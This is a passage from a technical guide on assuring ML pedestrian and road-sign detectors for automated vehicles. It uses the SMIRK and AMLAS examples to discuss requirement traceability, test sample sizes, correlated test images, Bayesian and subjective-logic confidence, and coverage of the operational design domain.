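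The filter sometimes rejects a real person, which raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 metres from 173 to 193. Over all distances, it caused 21 additional misses, 16 of them among occluded pedestrians, the group on which the detector was already weakest. Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly for the rest of the encounter, so one wrongly rejected image can stop the car from braking for that person at all. The number of rejected images is therefore a poor measure of this risk, and the team would need to know how many separate pedestrians the filter rejected.

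Because the filter changes both kinds of error, all the figures have to come from the same configuration. For SMIRK, the claim would cover the YOLOv5s detector at a threshold of 0.448, followed by the autoencoder with a limit of 0.004. It would also include the restriction of the filter to objects at least 10 metres away, because the developers found the filter unreliable at close range. Any later change to the filter makes the results for both missed pedestrians and false positives out of date.

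### Do the measures match the requirements?

All six performance requirements have a favourable verdict, but several of the links are weaker than the table suggests.

Requirement 1 sets a limit on accuracy, which has no useful meaning for a detector because calculating it requires a count of true negatives. Borg and colleagues instead report a "TP rate" (true positive rate) of 96.0%, which is 101,320 true positives divided by 105,588 images. In most textbooks, the true positive rate is another name for recall, which divides by the number of pedestrians. Recall within 80 metres was 99.8%. The two figures differ because 4,095 of the images contain no pedestrian and so cannot produce a true positive, which means even a perfect detector would have reached a TP rate of only 96.1%.

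In this case, the unusual formula made the test harder, since 93% of all images corresponds to a recall of about 96.8%. But the result depends on how many empty images the developers included. If 8% of the images had been empty, a perfect detector would have failed. The false negative rate in requirement 2 also divides by all images, so empty images make that test easier. In SMIRK they only lower the rate from 0.30% to 0.28%, but a team could halve its reported miss rate by adding enough images of empty road.

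The denominator matters more for ghost braking. Like the overall precision, the 0.42% is mostly an average over images of pedestrians. Subtracting the results for pedestrians from the totals leaves 708 images of spheres and cones within 80 metres. The detector alone reported a pedestrian in 428 of them, or 60%. The limit of 0.1% would have allowed 105 false positives, so a detector that mistook one in seven spheres or cones for a person could have passed. Dividing by the images of spheres and cones alone would measure the hazard much more closely.

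Requirement 4 has the opposite fault, a sound measure with the wrong limit. It allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the paper's results table allows 3%. The internal results of 0.21% and 0.24% satisfy both limits, so the discrepancy has no effect there. It matters on the verification data, where the combined system had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the 3% limit but not the 1% limit.

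Testing can also leave out the conditions attached to a requirement. SMIRK's performance requirements apply when the time to collision is below four seconds. But in the scripts that generated the images, the car stands still while the pedestrian moves, and the results cover all images within a given distance. They include many pedestrians who are not about to collide with anything and cannot show separately how the detector performs on those who are.

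### Pedestrians at the edge of the picture

The clearest weakness in SMIRK's results is with occluded pedestrians, who account for 169 of the detector's 191 misses. Adding the filter lowers recall for them from 78% to 76%. If the 7% limit on misses applied to this slice, the combined system's miss rate would be more than three times the limit.

No performance requirement applies to the slice alone, and the robustness requirements have no numbers. One of them requires the component to "perform as required in all situations" the car may encounter within the ODD, for pedestrians within 50 metres and in the camera's view. The detector missed only 18 pedestrians beyond 50 metres, so at least 151 of the 169 misses were within that distance. Borg and colleagues note that accuracy was consistent across the other slices and treat this as support for the robustness requirements. They also record the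 weakness in SMIRK's log of erroneous behaviour and call it expected, because occlusion is a known difficulty for object detection, but an expected failure can still be dangerous.

SMIRK's data requirements explicitly call for images with partial views of pedestrians crossing the road, which suggests that the developers meant the system to handle them. This weakens the possible argument that the safety requirement does not apply to a person only partly in the picture because that person is not yet in the camera's view. The safety requirement should specify whether it covers partly visible people before anyone looks at the results.

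Many pedestrians at the edge of one image are in full view a fraction of a second later, and a short delay in detecting them might do no harm. But some pedestrians on a collision course stay at the edge. If a car and a pedestrian are going to collide and neither changes speed or direction, the pedestrian stays at the same angle to the car while coming closer. SMIRK's camera covers 45 degrees, or 22.5 degrees on each side if it points straight ahead. Someone running straight across the road at 4 metres per second, on course to collide with a car doing about 35 km/h, stays at 22.5 degrees and so remains at the edge of the picture until the impact. Because the car in the test images is stationary, pedestrians pass through the edge instead of staying there, and the slice is probably smaller than its importance warrants.

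Paterson and colleagues handle robustness in a way that would have exposed the problem sooner. They list the conditions that might affect a stop-sign detector, such as four levels of rain, four of fog, and signs that are up to 50% obscured, and require the detector to keep to its performance limit over all of them. This gives the robustness requirement a numerical limit, but the wording is still ambiguous. A team might take it to mean that each of the 1,728 combinations of conditions must reach the limit, or only that their average must.

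### What an averaged measure hides

The limit in the stop-sign example is itself an average. The example's three safety requirements cover missed signs, false detections and the position of the sign, which must be correct to within 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues replace all three with one ML requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90.

To calculate average precision, a program ranks all of a detector's boxes by confidence, then lowers the decision threshold step by step and records the precision and recall at each step. Average precision is roughly the area under the curve that joins these points, so a detector that finds everything without false alarms scores close to 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over several kinds of object, and often over several IoU limits too. Average precision is useful for ranking candidate models, and SMIRK's developers chose their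 model by its average precision at an IoU of 0.5. But as an acceptance criterion, it hides several things that matter for safety.

- The threshold. The measure covers all thresholds, but the car uses one. SMIRK's filter cut the false positives from 711 to 20 over the whole test set, while average precision moved only from 0.994 to 0.995. The detector that failed requirement 3 and the combination that passed it are almost indistinguishable.
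- Weak slices. For occluded pedestrians, average precision was 0.92. A detector that misses more than a fifth of these people at its actual threshold would still pass a limit of 0.90.
- The kind of error. A score of 0.90 may come from a detector that overlooks signs or from one that reports signs where there are none. The two put the car at risk in different ways.
- Weak classes. In an invented example with ten kinds of road sign, nine score 0.95 and the stop sign scores 0.50. The mean is 0.905, and the model passes.

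Average precision can be the same for a slice with no errors as for a set with many. SMIRK's detector made no errors on pedestrians between 50 and 80 metres away, and its average precision there was 0.995. The combined system had the same score on the whole set, despite 212 misses.

Paterson and colleagues recognise that the limit needs support, so they ask the team to show that the three original requirements are satisfied. The team does this by working out distances from the video images and demonstrating that an IoU which violates the mAP limit also violates the position requirement. As worded, this demonstration would show only that the mAP limit is no stricter than the position requirement. A reviewer needs to know the converse, that any detector which violates the position requirement also fails the mAP limit, because only then does a pass on mAP guarantee correct positions.

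The same paper acknowledges that a single value can rarely define a safe level of performance. Hawkins and colleagues are blunter, and expect that relying too heavily on one measure will produce systems that pass their criteria but behave in unintended ways. The simplest remedy is to test missed signs, false detections and position errors separately at the threshold the car will use, and to use mAP only for comparing candidate models.

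### A template for the traceability table

A traceability table records the whole chain for each requirement, so a reviewer can check every link without searching several documents. A matrix in SMIRK's safety case connects its ML requirements to its data requirements. It has no column for the requirement that the data contain both positive and negative examples, although false positives depend heavily on that requirement. A table for test results needs the fields below. The entries use SMIRK's figures for the detector and filter together, but unlike the published case, the ghost-braking entry counts only images of objects and the 7% limit applies to occluded pedestrians.

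| Field | Ghost braking | Occluded pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Car brakes without a pedestrian in its path | Car fails to brake for a pedestrian |
| Allocated requirement | Reject false positives unlike the training data | Identify pedestrians less than four seconds from collision |
| ML safety requirement | False positives within 80 m stay below a stated limit | Performance holds in all situations in the ODD |
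| Limit and its source | Still to derive from a tolerable rate of ghost braking | 7%, carried over from requirement 2 |
| Measure | Objects reported as pedestrians ÷ images of objects | Missed pedestrians ÷ pedestrians present |
| Test data | 708 images of spheres and cones within 80 m | 778 images in which the pedestrian's box touches the edge |
| Decision rule | Observed rate must not exceed the limit | Observed rate must not exceed the limit |
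| Model | Detector at 0.448, filter at 0.004, active from 10 m | Same |
| Result | 0 of 708 | 185 of 778, or 24% |
| Verdict | None until a limit exists | Not met |
| Open points | Only two shapes; filter inactive within 10 m | Effect on braking distance; who accepts the risk |

Both columns use the simplest possible decision rule, which does not account for how far chance could have shifted the result.

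The table is useful partly because some entries reveal problems. An excellent result for ghost braking can't be judged a pass or a fail until the team derives a limit for it. For occluded pedestrians, the team has to retrain the model, narrow the claim or explain why the car can tolerate the misses. Without a limit for that slice, a recall of 78% could not count as a failure. Borg and colleagues linked the slice to a data requirement about camera angles, while a neighbouring requirement deals with partial views.

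The developers should complete every field down to the model, and record the date, before they run the internal test. After the test, they can read the table from the hazards down to find requirements without a result, and from the results up to find bad results that no requirement covers. If they find a bad result that no requirement covers, they have probably left out a requirement and should return to the hazard analysis.

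## How many test cases are enough?

A team that only checks whether the observed rate is within the limit will pass many models that should fail. Suppose a detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians, but its true miss rate, the rate it would show over an unlimited number of cases like those in the test, is 8%. If the team tests it on 100 pedestrians, it will miss seven or fewer about 45% of the time and pass by luck. A detector with a true miss rate of 10% would still pass about 20% of the time. The same problem affects measures for which higher is better. A recall of 95% on 100 cases meets a minimum of 93%, but the true recall may be below 93%.

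A good model can also fail by chance. If the detector's true miss rate were 6%, it would miss eight or more of the 100 pedestrians in a quarter of tests. The team therefore needs a decision rule with a stated probability of passing a bad model, and enough test cases that a good model is likely to pass.

### An upper bound on the failure rate

The usual rule compares the limit with the highest failure rate that is still plausible given the results. Engineers can calculate it with the Clopper–Pearson bound, which two statisticians published in 1934. It is "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself and not a bell-curve approximation, which works badly when failures are rare. For *k* failures in *n* independent cases, the upper bound is the rate *p* at which the chance of seeing *k* or fewer failures is 5%:

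Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, with the sum running from *i* = 0 to *i* = *k*.

Suppose the detector must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians, and it misses 5 of 100 in a test. If its true miss rate were 7%, it would do this well or better in 29% of such tests, so the result doesn't rule out 7%. At a true rate of 10.2%, the chance drops to 5%, so the 95% upper confidence bound is 10.2%. Because that bound is above 7%, the test doesn't show that the detector meets the limit.

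The 95% confidence describes the rule, meaning that if a team always requires the bound to be within the limit, a model whose true failure rate is over the limit will pass at most one time in 20. There is no mathematical reason to prefer 95%. For a hazard as hard to counteract as ghost braking, a team could reasonably use 99%, which takes about 50% more test cases.

When there are no failures, the equation reduces to (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. A team that wants to show a rate of at most *p* therefore needs

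*n* ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

cases without a failure. For small rates this is close to 3 ÷ *p*. The table gives the numbers for three limits and for tests that allow one or two failures. The last two columns show how often a good model would pass the test for the 1% limit.

| Failures allowed | Cases for a 1% limit | Cases for 0.1% | Cases for 0.01% | Passes if true rate is 0.5% | Passes if true rate is 0.1% |
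|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 | 47,437 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 | 62,956 | 39% | 97% |

A single failure raises the number of cases required by 58%. If a team plans for 299 cases and sees one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.58%, which is above the 1% limit.

If the team then runs another 174 cases and claims a pass with one failure in 473, it has given the model two chances. A model with a true failure rate of exactly 1% passes the first test 5.0% of the time and passes on the second attempt another 2.6% of the time, so the risk of a wrong pass is 7.6%. A team that wants the option of extending the test should plan for it in advance and use a stricter rule at each stage.

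The last two columns show why a model needs a margin. A model whose true failure rate is half the limit will usually fail the zero-failure test. For a 90% chance of passing, the true failure rate has to be about 1/28 of the limit. Developers can judge from their results on development data whether a candidate has that much margin. If it doesn't, they can collect more test cases and allow a few failures.

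### When 139,526 images are not 139,526 cases

All these numbers apply only if the test cases are independent, and SMIRK's internal test images are not. The 139,526 images come from 1,272 simulated scenarios, 616 for each of two pedestrians and 20 for each of two shapes. Each scenario shows one person or object moving in a straight line at a constant speed, with an average of about 110 images taken at ten per second.

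When Borg and colleagues divided up SMIRK's development data, they kept all images from a video sequence in the same part, because otherwise almost identical images would have ended up in both the training and the validation set. Because such images are so similar, a second image of a scenario adds little evidence beyond the first.

The misses in the published results occur in clusters. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed 173 of 101,493 pedestrians. Borg and colleagues counted 216 sequences of five images with two or more misses, out of 101,564, when there would have been about 3 if the misses had occurred at random.

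Survey statisticians have long dealt with the same problem, for example when they interview several members of one household. They divide the number of cases by the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases in the same group. If ρ is 0, the images in a scenario are independent. If ρ is 1, they all succeed or all fail together, and a scenario counts as a single case. The result is the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. Nobody has published ρ for SMIRK, so the table uses assumed values.

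| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Lowest limit that a test without failures could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 139,526 | 0.002% |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 66,900 | 0.004% |
| 0.1 | 11.9 | 11,800 | 0.025% |
| 0.5 | 55.3 | 2,500 | 0.12% |
| 1 | 109.7 | 1,272 | 0.24% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in the data, halves the effective sample size. At a correlation of 0.5, the whole test set would be too small to support a limit of 0.1%.

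A team can estimate ρ from its own results by comparing how much the failure rate varies between scenarios with how much it would vary by chance. It can also avoid needing ρ by treating each scenario as one test case, which the system passes if it detects the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. This fits the hazard better and makes it more plausible that the formulas for independent cases apply.

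How much the correction matters depends on the failure rate the requirement allows. SMIRK's second requirement allows the system to miss 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and the detector and filter together missed 193 of 58,050. Counting each group of 110 images as one case would leave about 530 cases with two failures. The upper bound on the miss rate would then be 1.2%, still far below the limit.

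In the tests for ghost braking, SMIRK with its filter reported no pedestrians in the 708 images of spheres and cones within 80 metres. If those images were independent, the upper bound on the false positive rate would be 0.42%, about four times the developers' limit of 0.1%. But the images come from at most 32 crossings, because each shape crosses from two sides at eight distances up to 80 metres. With no failures in 32 crossings, the upper bound is 8.9% of crossings. Showing that SMIRK meets the 0.1% limit would take 2,995 independent cases without a failure. The 7% limit on missed pedestrians would take only 42 without a miss, and SMIRK has 1,232 pedestrian scenarios, so the stricter requirement has much less evidence.

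### What two pedestrians can show about appearance

One of SMIRK's robustness requirements is that the component must identify pedestrians irrespective of their appearance. The internal test data contain two appearances, a woman in casual clothes and a man in business casual clothes. That makes two independent test cases for this requirement, however many images the developers generate of each. If the detector passes both, the 95% upper bound on the share of appearances it would fail on is 1 − √0.05, or 78%. To show that it fails on at most 10% of appearances, a team would need to test 29 appearances chosen at random, with no failures.

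This can hide failures that show up in the verification data, which contain three other appearances: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Within 50 metres, the detector and filter together missed 0.31% of images in the internal test and 3.2% in the verification test, about ten times the rate. The increase came from the filter, since the detector's own miss rate was slightly lower on the new people. Over all distances, the filter added 2,762 misses, and 2,546 of them were images of the construction worker. Borg and colleagues do not discuss the reason, but the filter's training images showed nobody in work clothes.

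The result still met the 7% limit. SMIRK's developers can also argue that they tested every pedestrian in the operational design domain, because they define those pedestrians as the eight figures in the simulator's catalogue and had tried all eight by the end of verification. Few real projects could use this defence. The internal test covered only two of the figures, so it could not support the appearance requirement on its own, and the safety case should have treated the claim that the model meets this requirement as depending on the verification results.

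### Small slices and many tests at once

A slice has fewer cases than the whole set, so the bound on its recall is looser. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a pedestrian detector on a public collection of driving images and sorted the results by weather and time of day. Over all conditions, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 65%. In fog at dawn or dusk, it found 5 of 22. They class this slice as one where recall seems adequate but more data would help. Their figures point to a weakness, because even the upper bound on the slice's recall is only 42%. However, that calculation treats the 22 people as independent, and several may have been in the same photograph.

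A small slice can therefore be enough to show that a model is bad, but showing that it is good takes many more cases. SMIRK's 778 images of occluded pedestrians are another example. They average less than one per scenario, so they are much closer to independent cases than the rest of the data. The combined system missed 24% of them, and the lower bound on its true miss rate is 21%. Even if the images counted as only a quarter as many independent cases, the lower bound would still be about 19%, so chance can't explain a miss rate this far above 7%.

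The number of slices also grows quickly when conditions are combined. Showing 95% recall separately in each of the stop-sign detector's 1,728 combinations of conditions takes at least 59 independent cases per combination with no misses, or about 102,000 in total. Herd and colleagues expect the same difficulty with their method and suggest models that share information between similar conditions. Fewer cases are needed if the limit applies only to each individual condition, such as heavy rain or dense fog, and to the few combinations that the hazard analysis identifies as dangerous.

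Testing many slices or requirements at once raises the question of multiplicity, because each test has its own risk of a wrong answer. How the team should handle this depends on what it does with the results.

- The team claims that the model meets every requirement, as claim G4.2 in AMLAS does. It needs no correction. For the claim to be false, at least one requirement must be unmet, and the model has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that one. The cost falls on good models: with 20 tests, each of which the model has a 90% chance of passing, it passes all of them only 12% of the time.
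- The team tests 20 slices and claims only those that pass, perhaps by narrowing the operational design domain to match. It does need a correction. If the model were just over the limit on all 20, the chance of at least one wrong pass would be 64%, assuming that the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 20. A zero-failure test for a 1% limit then takes 597 cases per slice instead of 299.
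- The team searches many slices for weaknesses. Some will look bad by chance, but a false alarm here costs only some extra testing. The team can collect new cases for the suspicious slice and test it again, without first deciding that the result was probably bad luck.

Trying many candidate models on the same test data creates a related problem, which needs its own treatment.

### Bayesian and subjective-logic methods

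A reviewer wants to know how probable it is that the model meets its requirement. Unlike a confidence bound, a Bayesian calculation gives that probability. It starts with a prior, a distribution expressing what the team believes about the failure rate before the test, and updates it with the results.

Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) apply this way of thinking to safety requirements in *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*. They argue that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, how to choose its target value, and how much confidence the results justify. They express each piece of evidence as an opinion in subjective logic, a calculus for uncertain beliefs, and combine the opinions to determine how much confidence a statement about the requirement deserves.

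An opinion splits a total of 1 into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* successes and *s* failures,

belief = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2).

The 2 is the weight of the prior, so uncertainty starts at 1 and shrinks as cases accumulate. An opinion also has a base rate, the probability assigned to success before any evidence, which is usually 0.5. With these values, an opinion is another way of writing a Beta distribution with parameters *r* + 1 and *s* + 1. This is the standard Bayesian result for a prior that makes every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely.

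Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, trained a network to classify German traffic signs and tested it on 480 images of construction signs, because a car that misses one may fail to hand control back to the driver. The network found 470. The table adds an invented requirement of at least 97% recall and an invented second batch of 300 images with two misses.

| | Found | Missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability that recall is at least 97% |
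|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3% |
| After 480 images | 470 | 10 | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 85.5% |
| After 780 images | 768 | 12 | 0.982 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 99.3% |

The observed recall after the first test was 97.9%, above the invented limit, but the probability of meeting the limit was only 85.5%. If the team had decided in advance to require a 95% probability, the network would have failed after the first test and passed after the second batch. The Clopper–Pearson bound gives the same results, with an upper bound on the miss rate of 3.5% after the first test and 2.5% after the second. The two methods agree because the Bayesian calculation with a flat prior differs from the exact bound by a single additional success.

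Herd and Burton recommend a conservative recall estimate of 95.6% for this network, the lower end of their reported 95% interval of 0.956 to 0.991. Recalculating the 95% interval from the same counts gives about 0.962 to 0.989, and the printed figures match a 99% interval. The mistake makes the estimate more cautious, but a safety case that copied the interval would give the wrong confidence level.

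Subjective logic adds more than notation when it combines different kinds of evidence. Herd and Burton reduce their trust in the recall figure according to how well the model's confidence scores match its actual success rate (calibration), and then according to how much of the operational design domain the test images cover. Each step, called trust discounting, multiplies the belief in recall by the belief in the other evidence and moves the remainder to uncertainty. Discounting for calibration lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.94. Discounting for coverage then lowers it to 0.91 if the data cover 99% of the specified combinations of conditions, or to 0.70 if they cover 90%.

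Discounting is sensible in principle, because a test that omits a tenth of the conditions deserves less trust. The size of the discount is harder to defend. Poor calibration may cause misses, but those misses are already in the count of ten, so discounting for calibration appears to count them twice. The effect of a gap in coverage also depends on which conditions are missing, and a percentage doesn't show that. Herd and Burton acknowledge that the result measures "subjective trust" and that researchers still have to check how well it reflects the real statistical uncertainty. A team can use discounting to compare arguments or to decide where more evidence would help most, but it should base the pass/fail decision on the plain update on the test results and state its doubts about coverage separately.

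This advice rests on the distinction between the integrity and the validity of evidence, which Burton and Herd draw in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023). Confidence intervals concern integrity, such as whether there are enough test cases, while validity is about whether the evidence is the right evidence. At the far end of their scale, engineers don't know the structure of the problem well enough to give a reliable number and have to rely on judgement. More images from the same simulator would narrow SMIRK's confidence intervals without making the images any more like a real road.

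The update is simple enough to continue after release. *CUBICS* describes a system that records successes and failures for each combination of conditions and splits an observation if the conditions are uncertain. If the car estimates an 80% probability of rain, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) aims to do the same for confidence in the safety argument as a whole. The team should therefore keep its internal test results as counts for each condition, because a percentage alone isn't enough for the update.

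### Choosing the prior

The prior hardly matters when there is plenty of data. Herd and colleagues varied the prior's base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 while keeping its total weight at two cases. The estimated recall stayed at 0.65 for 4,242 people in clear daylight, but moved from 0.22 to 0.28 for the 22 people in fog. That is a change of nearly seven percentage points, though they describe it as roughly 3%. In their most extreme case, the test data contained one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. The observed recall is 0%, and the flat prior raises the estimate to 33%. Neither number should go into a safety case, except to show that more images of trucks are needed.

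A prior with more weight can decide the result by itself. Suppose a model must fail on at most 1% of cases, and the team believes from an earlier version that the failure rate is about 0.1%. The team expresses this as a prior worth 999 successes and one failure, without adding the flat prior's two cases. That prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.30%, so the model meets the requirement before anyone has tested it. After 299 successful cases the bound falls to 0.23%, but more than three-quarters of the evidence still comes from the old version.

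A reviewer can detect this by applying the acceptance criterion to the prior alone. If the model already passes, the test could hardly have changed the outcome. The team should write down the prior and its source before the test, then report the results with both that prior and a flat one. An informative prior is easiest to justify when it comes from a test of nearly the same model under the same conditions. Development results are a poor source because the team has tuned the model to the development data.

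### Rates that testing cannot reach

Every method requires roughly 3 ÷ *p* independent cases. A limit of one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases, and one in a million takes three million. For an hourly failure rate, hours of operation replace cases. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems prompted their work on the subject around 1990. Demonstrating such a rate with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 340 years for a thousand copies running in parallel.

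Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) shows that, without other evidence, software that has run for a certain time without failing has only about a 50% chance of running for the same time again without failing. The flat prior gives the same answer for test cases: after *n* successes, the chance that the next *n* also succeed is (*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1). A model that has passed 2,995 cases in a row has a 50% chance of passing the next 2,995 and a 9% chance of passing the next 30,000. Littlewood and Strigini also examined other evidence, including statistical models of how software improves as engineers fix faults, calculations from a system's structure, and good engineering practice. They concluded that combining these sources helps, but not enough to show that a system meets the most demanding failure rates.

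A computer can run a detector on millions of images in a day, but collecting millions of independent cases is still hard. If SMIRK's developers had generated ten times as many images by moving the same two people along slightly different paths, the design effect would have cancelled most of the gain.

A model-level limit should therefore be one that the available test cases can support. In the pedestrian-brake example, which uses invented figures, directly demonstrating the tolerable rate of one collision in 100 million kilometres would take 300 million kilometres of driving without such a collision. Demonstrating the limit derived from it for the detector, at most 0.5% of encounters missed, takes 598 independent encounters with no misses, or 947 with one miss.

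The calculation requires 598 encounters rather than 300 million kilometres because of its other figures, such as how often the driver brakes in time, so those figures need evidence too. The calculation also assumes that the detector and the driver fail independently. If a low sun blinds both the camera and the driver, the driver will often fail to see the pedestrians the detector misses, and the tolerable miss rate is lower than 0.5%.

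If the calculation gives a limit of 0.01% and the team can collect only 3,000 independent encounters, more images of the same encounters will not help. The engineers can add a second sensor that fails for different reasons, lower the car's top speed or exclude the conditions in which the detector is weakest, and then recalculate the limit for the model.

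## Does the test data represent the conditions of use?

A confidence bound applies only to cases like those in the test. If a detector finds 9,990 of 10,000 stop signs on dry afternoons, the team still has no evidence of how well it finds them in fog.

In AMLAS, this part of the case belongs to the Stage 3 data argument. Its top claim, G3.1, is that the data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient. One branch covers whether the team set the right requirements for the data. The other covers whether the data meet them, with a separate goal for each of four properties:

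- Relevance: the data resemble what the system will receive in use. The internal test images should look like images from the car's own camera on the roads where it will drive.
- Completeness: the data include all the conditions in which the model has to work. If the internal test data lack a condition, the model can fail in it without anyone noticing.
- Balance: the data contain enough samples of each class or condition. In development data, this helps the model learn rare classes. In the internal test data, it determines how precisely the team can measure each class, and it also changes the average score.
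- Accuracy: the measurements and labels are correct. A wrong label in the development data teaches the model a mistake, while one in the internal test data makes the count of failures wrong.

G3.1 makes one claim about all three data sets, which can hide a gap in one of them. A team could meet a requirement for heavy-rain images using only images in the development data, and so never test the model on heavy rain. The team should report each property separately for the internal test data.

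### German images for British roads

Paterson and colleagues set five data requirements for their stop-sign detector, intended for the UK, and sketch how a team might meet them. Each method leaves some doubt about the test result.

| Requirement | The team's answer | Doubt that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's camera | The camera is different, but its performance is comparable and its resolution identical | Signs may be smaller, darker or more blurred in the car's own images |
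| All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images come from Germany, so the team must remove those with irrelevant signs | Signs that exist only in the UK remain untested |
| Each labelled box contains the whole stop sign, even if something partly hides it | The labellers had training, and the team checked a random sample | A box much larger than the sign also complies |
| Every sign in the Highway Code has an equal number of samples | The team merged rare wildlife warnings into one class and dropped surplus speed-limit signs | The merged signs have no results of their own, and the average doesn't match the road |
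| The data include every viable combination of conditions | Heavy rain was too rare, so the team added synthetic images | The heavy-rain result depends partly on how realistic the synthetic rain is |

Identical resolution is weak evidence that the test camera and the car's camera are alike. Suppose both produce images 1,920 pixels wide, but the test camera's lens covers 45 degrees and the car's covers 90. A sign 75 centimetres wide and 80 metres away is about 22 pixels across in the test images and 9 in the car's. A detector could find nearly every sign in the test images and miss many signs when used in the car. The team could check this by mounting both cameras on one vehicle, driving past a few hundred signs and comparing how many the detector misses with each camera.

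Removing German signs also doesn't add the missing British ones. Even neighbouring countries have different signs. *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany* (2021) covers 24 classes of Austrian sign, four of which do not exist in Germany. British traffic also drives on the left, so signs usually appear in a different part of the picture. The team needs at least a small set of British images to find out whether the miss rate is higher on them.

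Reused data can have gaps that a test on the same data does not reveal. *Deep Learning for Large-Scale Traffic-Sign Detection and Recognition* (2019) introduced a collection of 13,239 road signs in 200 categories. The images came from a project to maintain an inventory of signs, so the photographers worked by day and avoided bad weather. The researchers assigned images at random to the training set or the test set. Both sets therefore have the same gaps, and a high score on this test set is no evidence of how well a model performs at night or in rain.

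### Covering combinations of conditions

Paterson and colleagues describe a shortage of data for a single condition, heavy rain. But their requirement covers combinations of conditions, and a data set can have many examples of heavy rain and many of darkness but none of heavy rain in the dark.

The AMLAS guidance shows how many conditions test data may need to cover, with the example of a system that sorts road signs into 43 classes. The engineers distinguish seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, from 0 to 70% of the sign hidden. That makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, or cells. When the engineers check the test data, they might find some cells empty. For example, there might be no 40 mph sign that is half hidden in light rain early in the morning.

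Most cells will be empty in practice. *Traffic Signs Detection and Recognition System using Deep Learning* (2020) used 900 images from a public German benchmark that also has 43 classes. Many classes had fewer than 20 examples. The stop sign had 32, which can fill at most 8% of the 392 cells each class has. The developers merged the 43 classes into four groups. Merging leaves fewer cells empty, but the model can then score well on "danger signs" while nearly always missing one particular warning sign.

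Engineers can also remove irrelevant cells. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The researchers divided the difference in height into 100 ranges, the pilot's own vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60, which gives 192,000 cells. They then removed cells in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically or are too far apart in height to meet in the time left. This left 76,416 cells, of which 1.97 million rows of existing data covered only 2,001, or 2.6%. The same data had covered 6,455 of the original cells, so the researchers considered more than two-thirds of the covered cells irrelevant.

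The researchers intended to remove a cell only if it was provably infeasible or non-critical, but one of their rules also removes cells that are neither. For example, two aircraft that are 50 feet apart in height and separating at 300 feet per minute will be only 75 feet apart five seconds later, which is within the paper's own 100-foot threshold for a near collision. The researchers had already made their biggest reduction, from 55 million cells to 192,000, by treating two other variables as fixed, including the vertical speed of the other aircraft. Even full coverage of the remaining cells would therefore provide no evidence about encounters in which the other aircraft climbs.

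Covering only small groups of conditions takes fewer tests. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires a test for every admissible combination of any two or three influential factors, and tests at the edges of each range. In the road-sign example, 344 well-chosen images would cover every pair of conditions, and 2,408 would cover every set of three. These tests can still miss a failure that occurs only when all four conditions combine, such as one particular sign, half hidden, in heavy fog at night.

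For each cell that stays empty, the team should record one of these reasons:

- The combination can't occur. The reason should be a physical or legal fact that a reviewer can check.
- It can occur but can't cause harm. This needs an argument from the hazard analysis.
- It is too rare to matter. Here the team needs an estimate of how often it occurs and how bad a failure would be, since rare conditions are often the dangerous ones.
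- Nearby cells make it unnecessary. If the model does well on a 40 mph sign with 40% and 60% hidden, it will probably do well at 50%. The team can test this reasoning by predicting the results of some filled cells from their neighbours.
- Nobody has tested it. The team then has to collect images, exclude the condition from the operational design domain or accept the gap openly.

Stefani and colleagues count a cell as covered once it contains a single scenario. They point out that this shows only that someone has tested the region, not that the model behaves correctly there.

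### Why a balanced test set gives the wrong failure rate

Balanced and complete test data help a team find conditions where the model performs poorly, but they distort its average performance. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) distinguishes completeness, meaning that the data cover all combinations of conditions, from representativeness, meaning that the data follow the distribution of conditions in the operational design domain. A test set with equal numbers of examples from every condition is complete but seldom representative.

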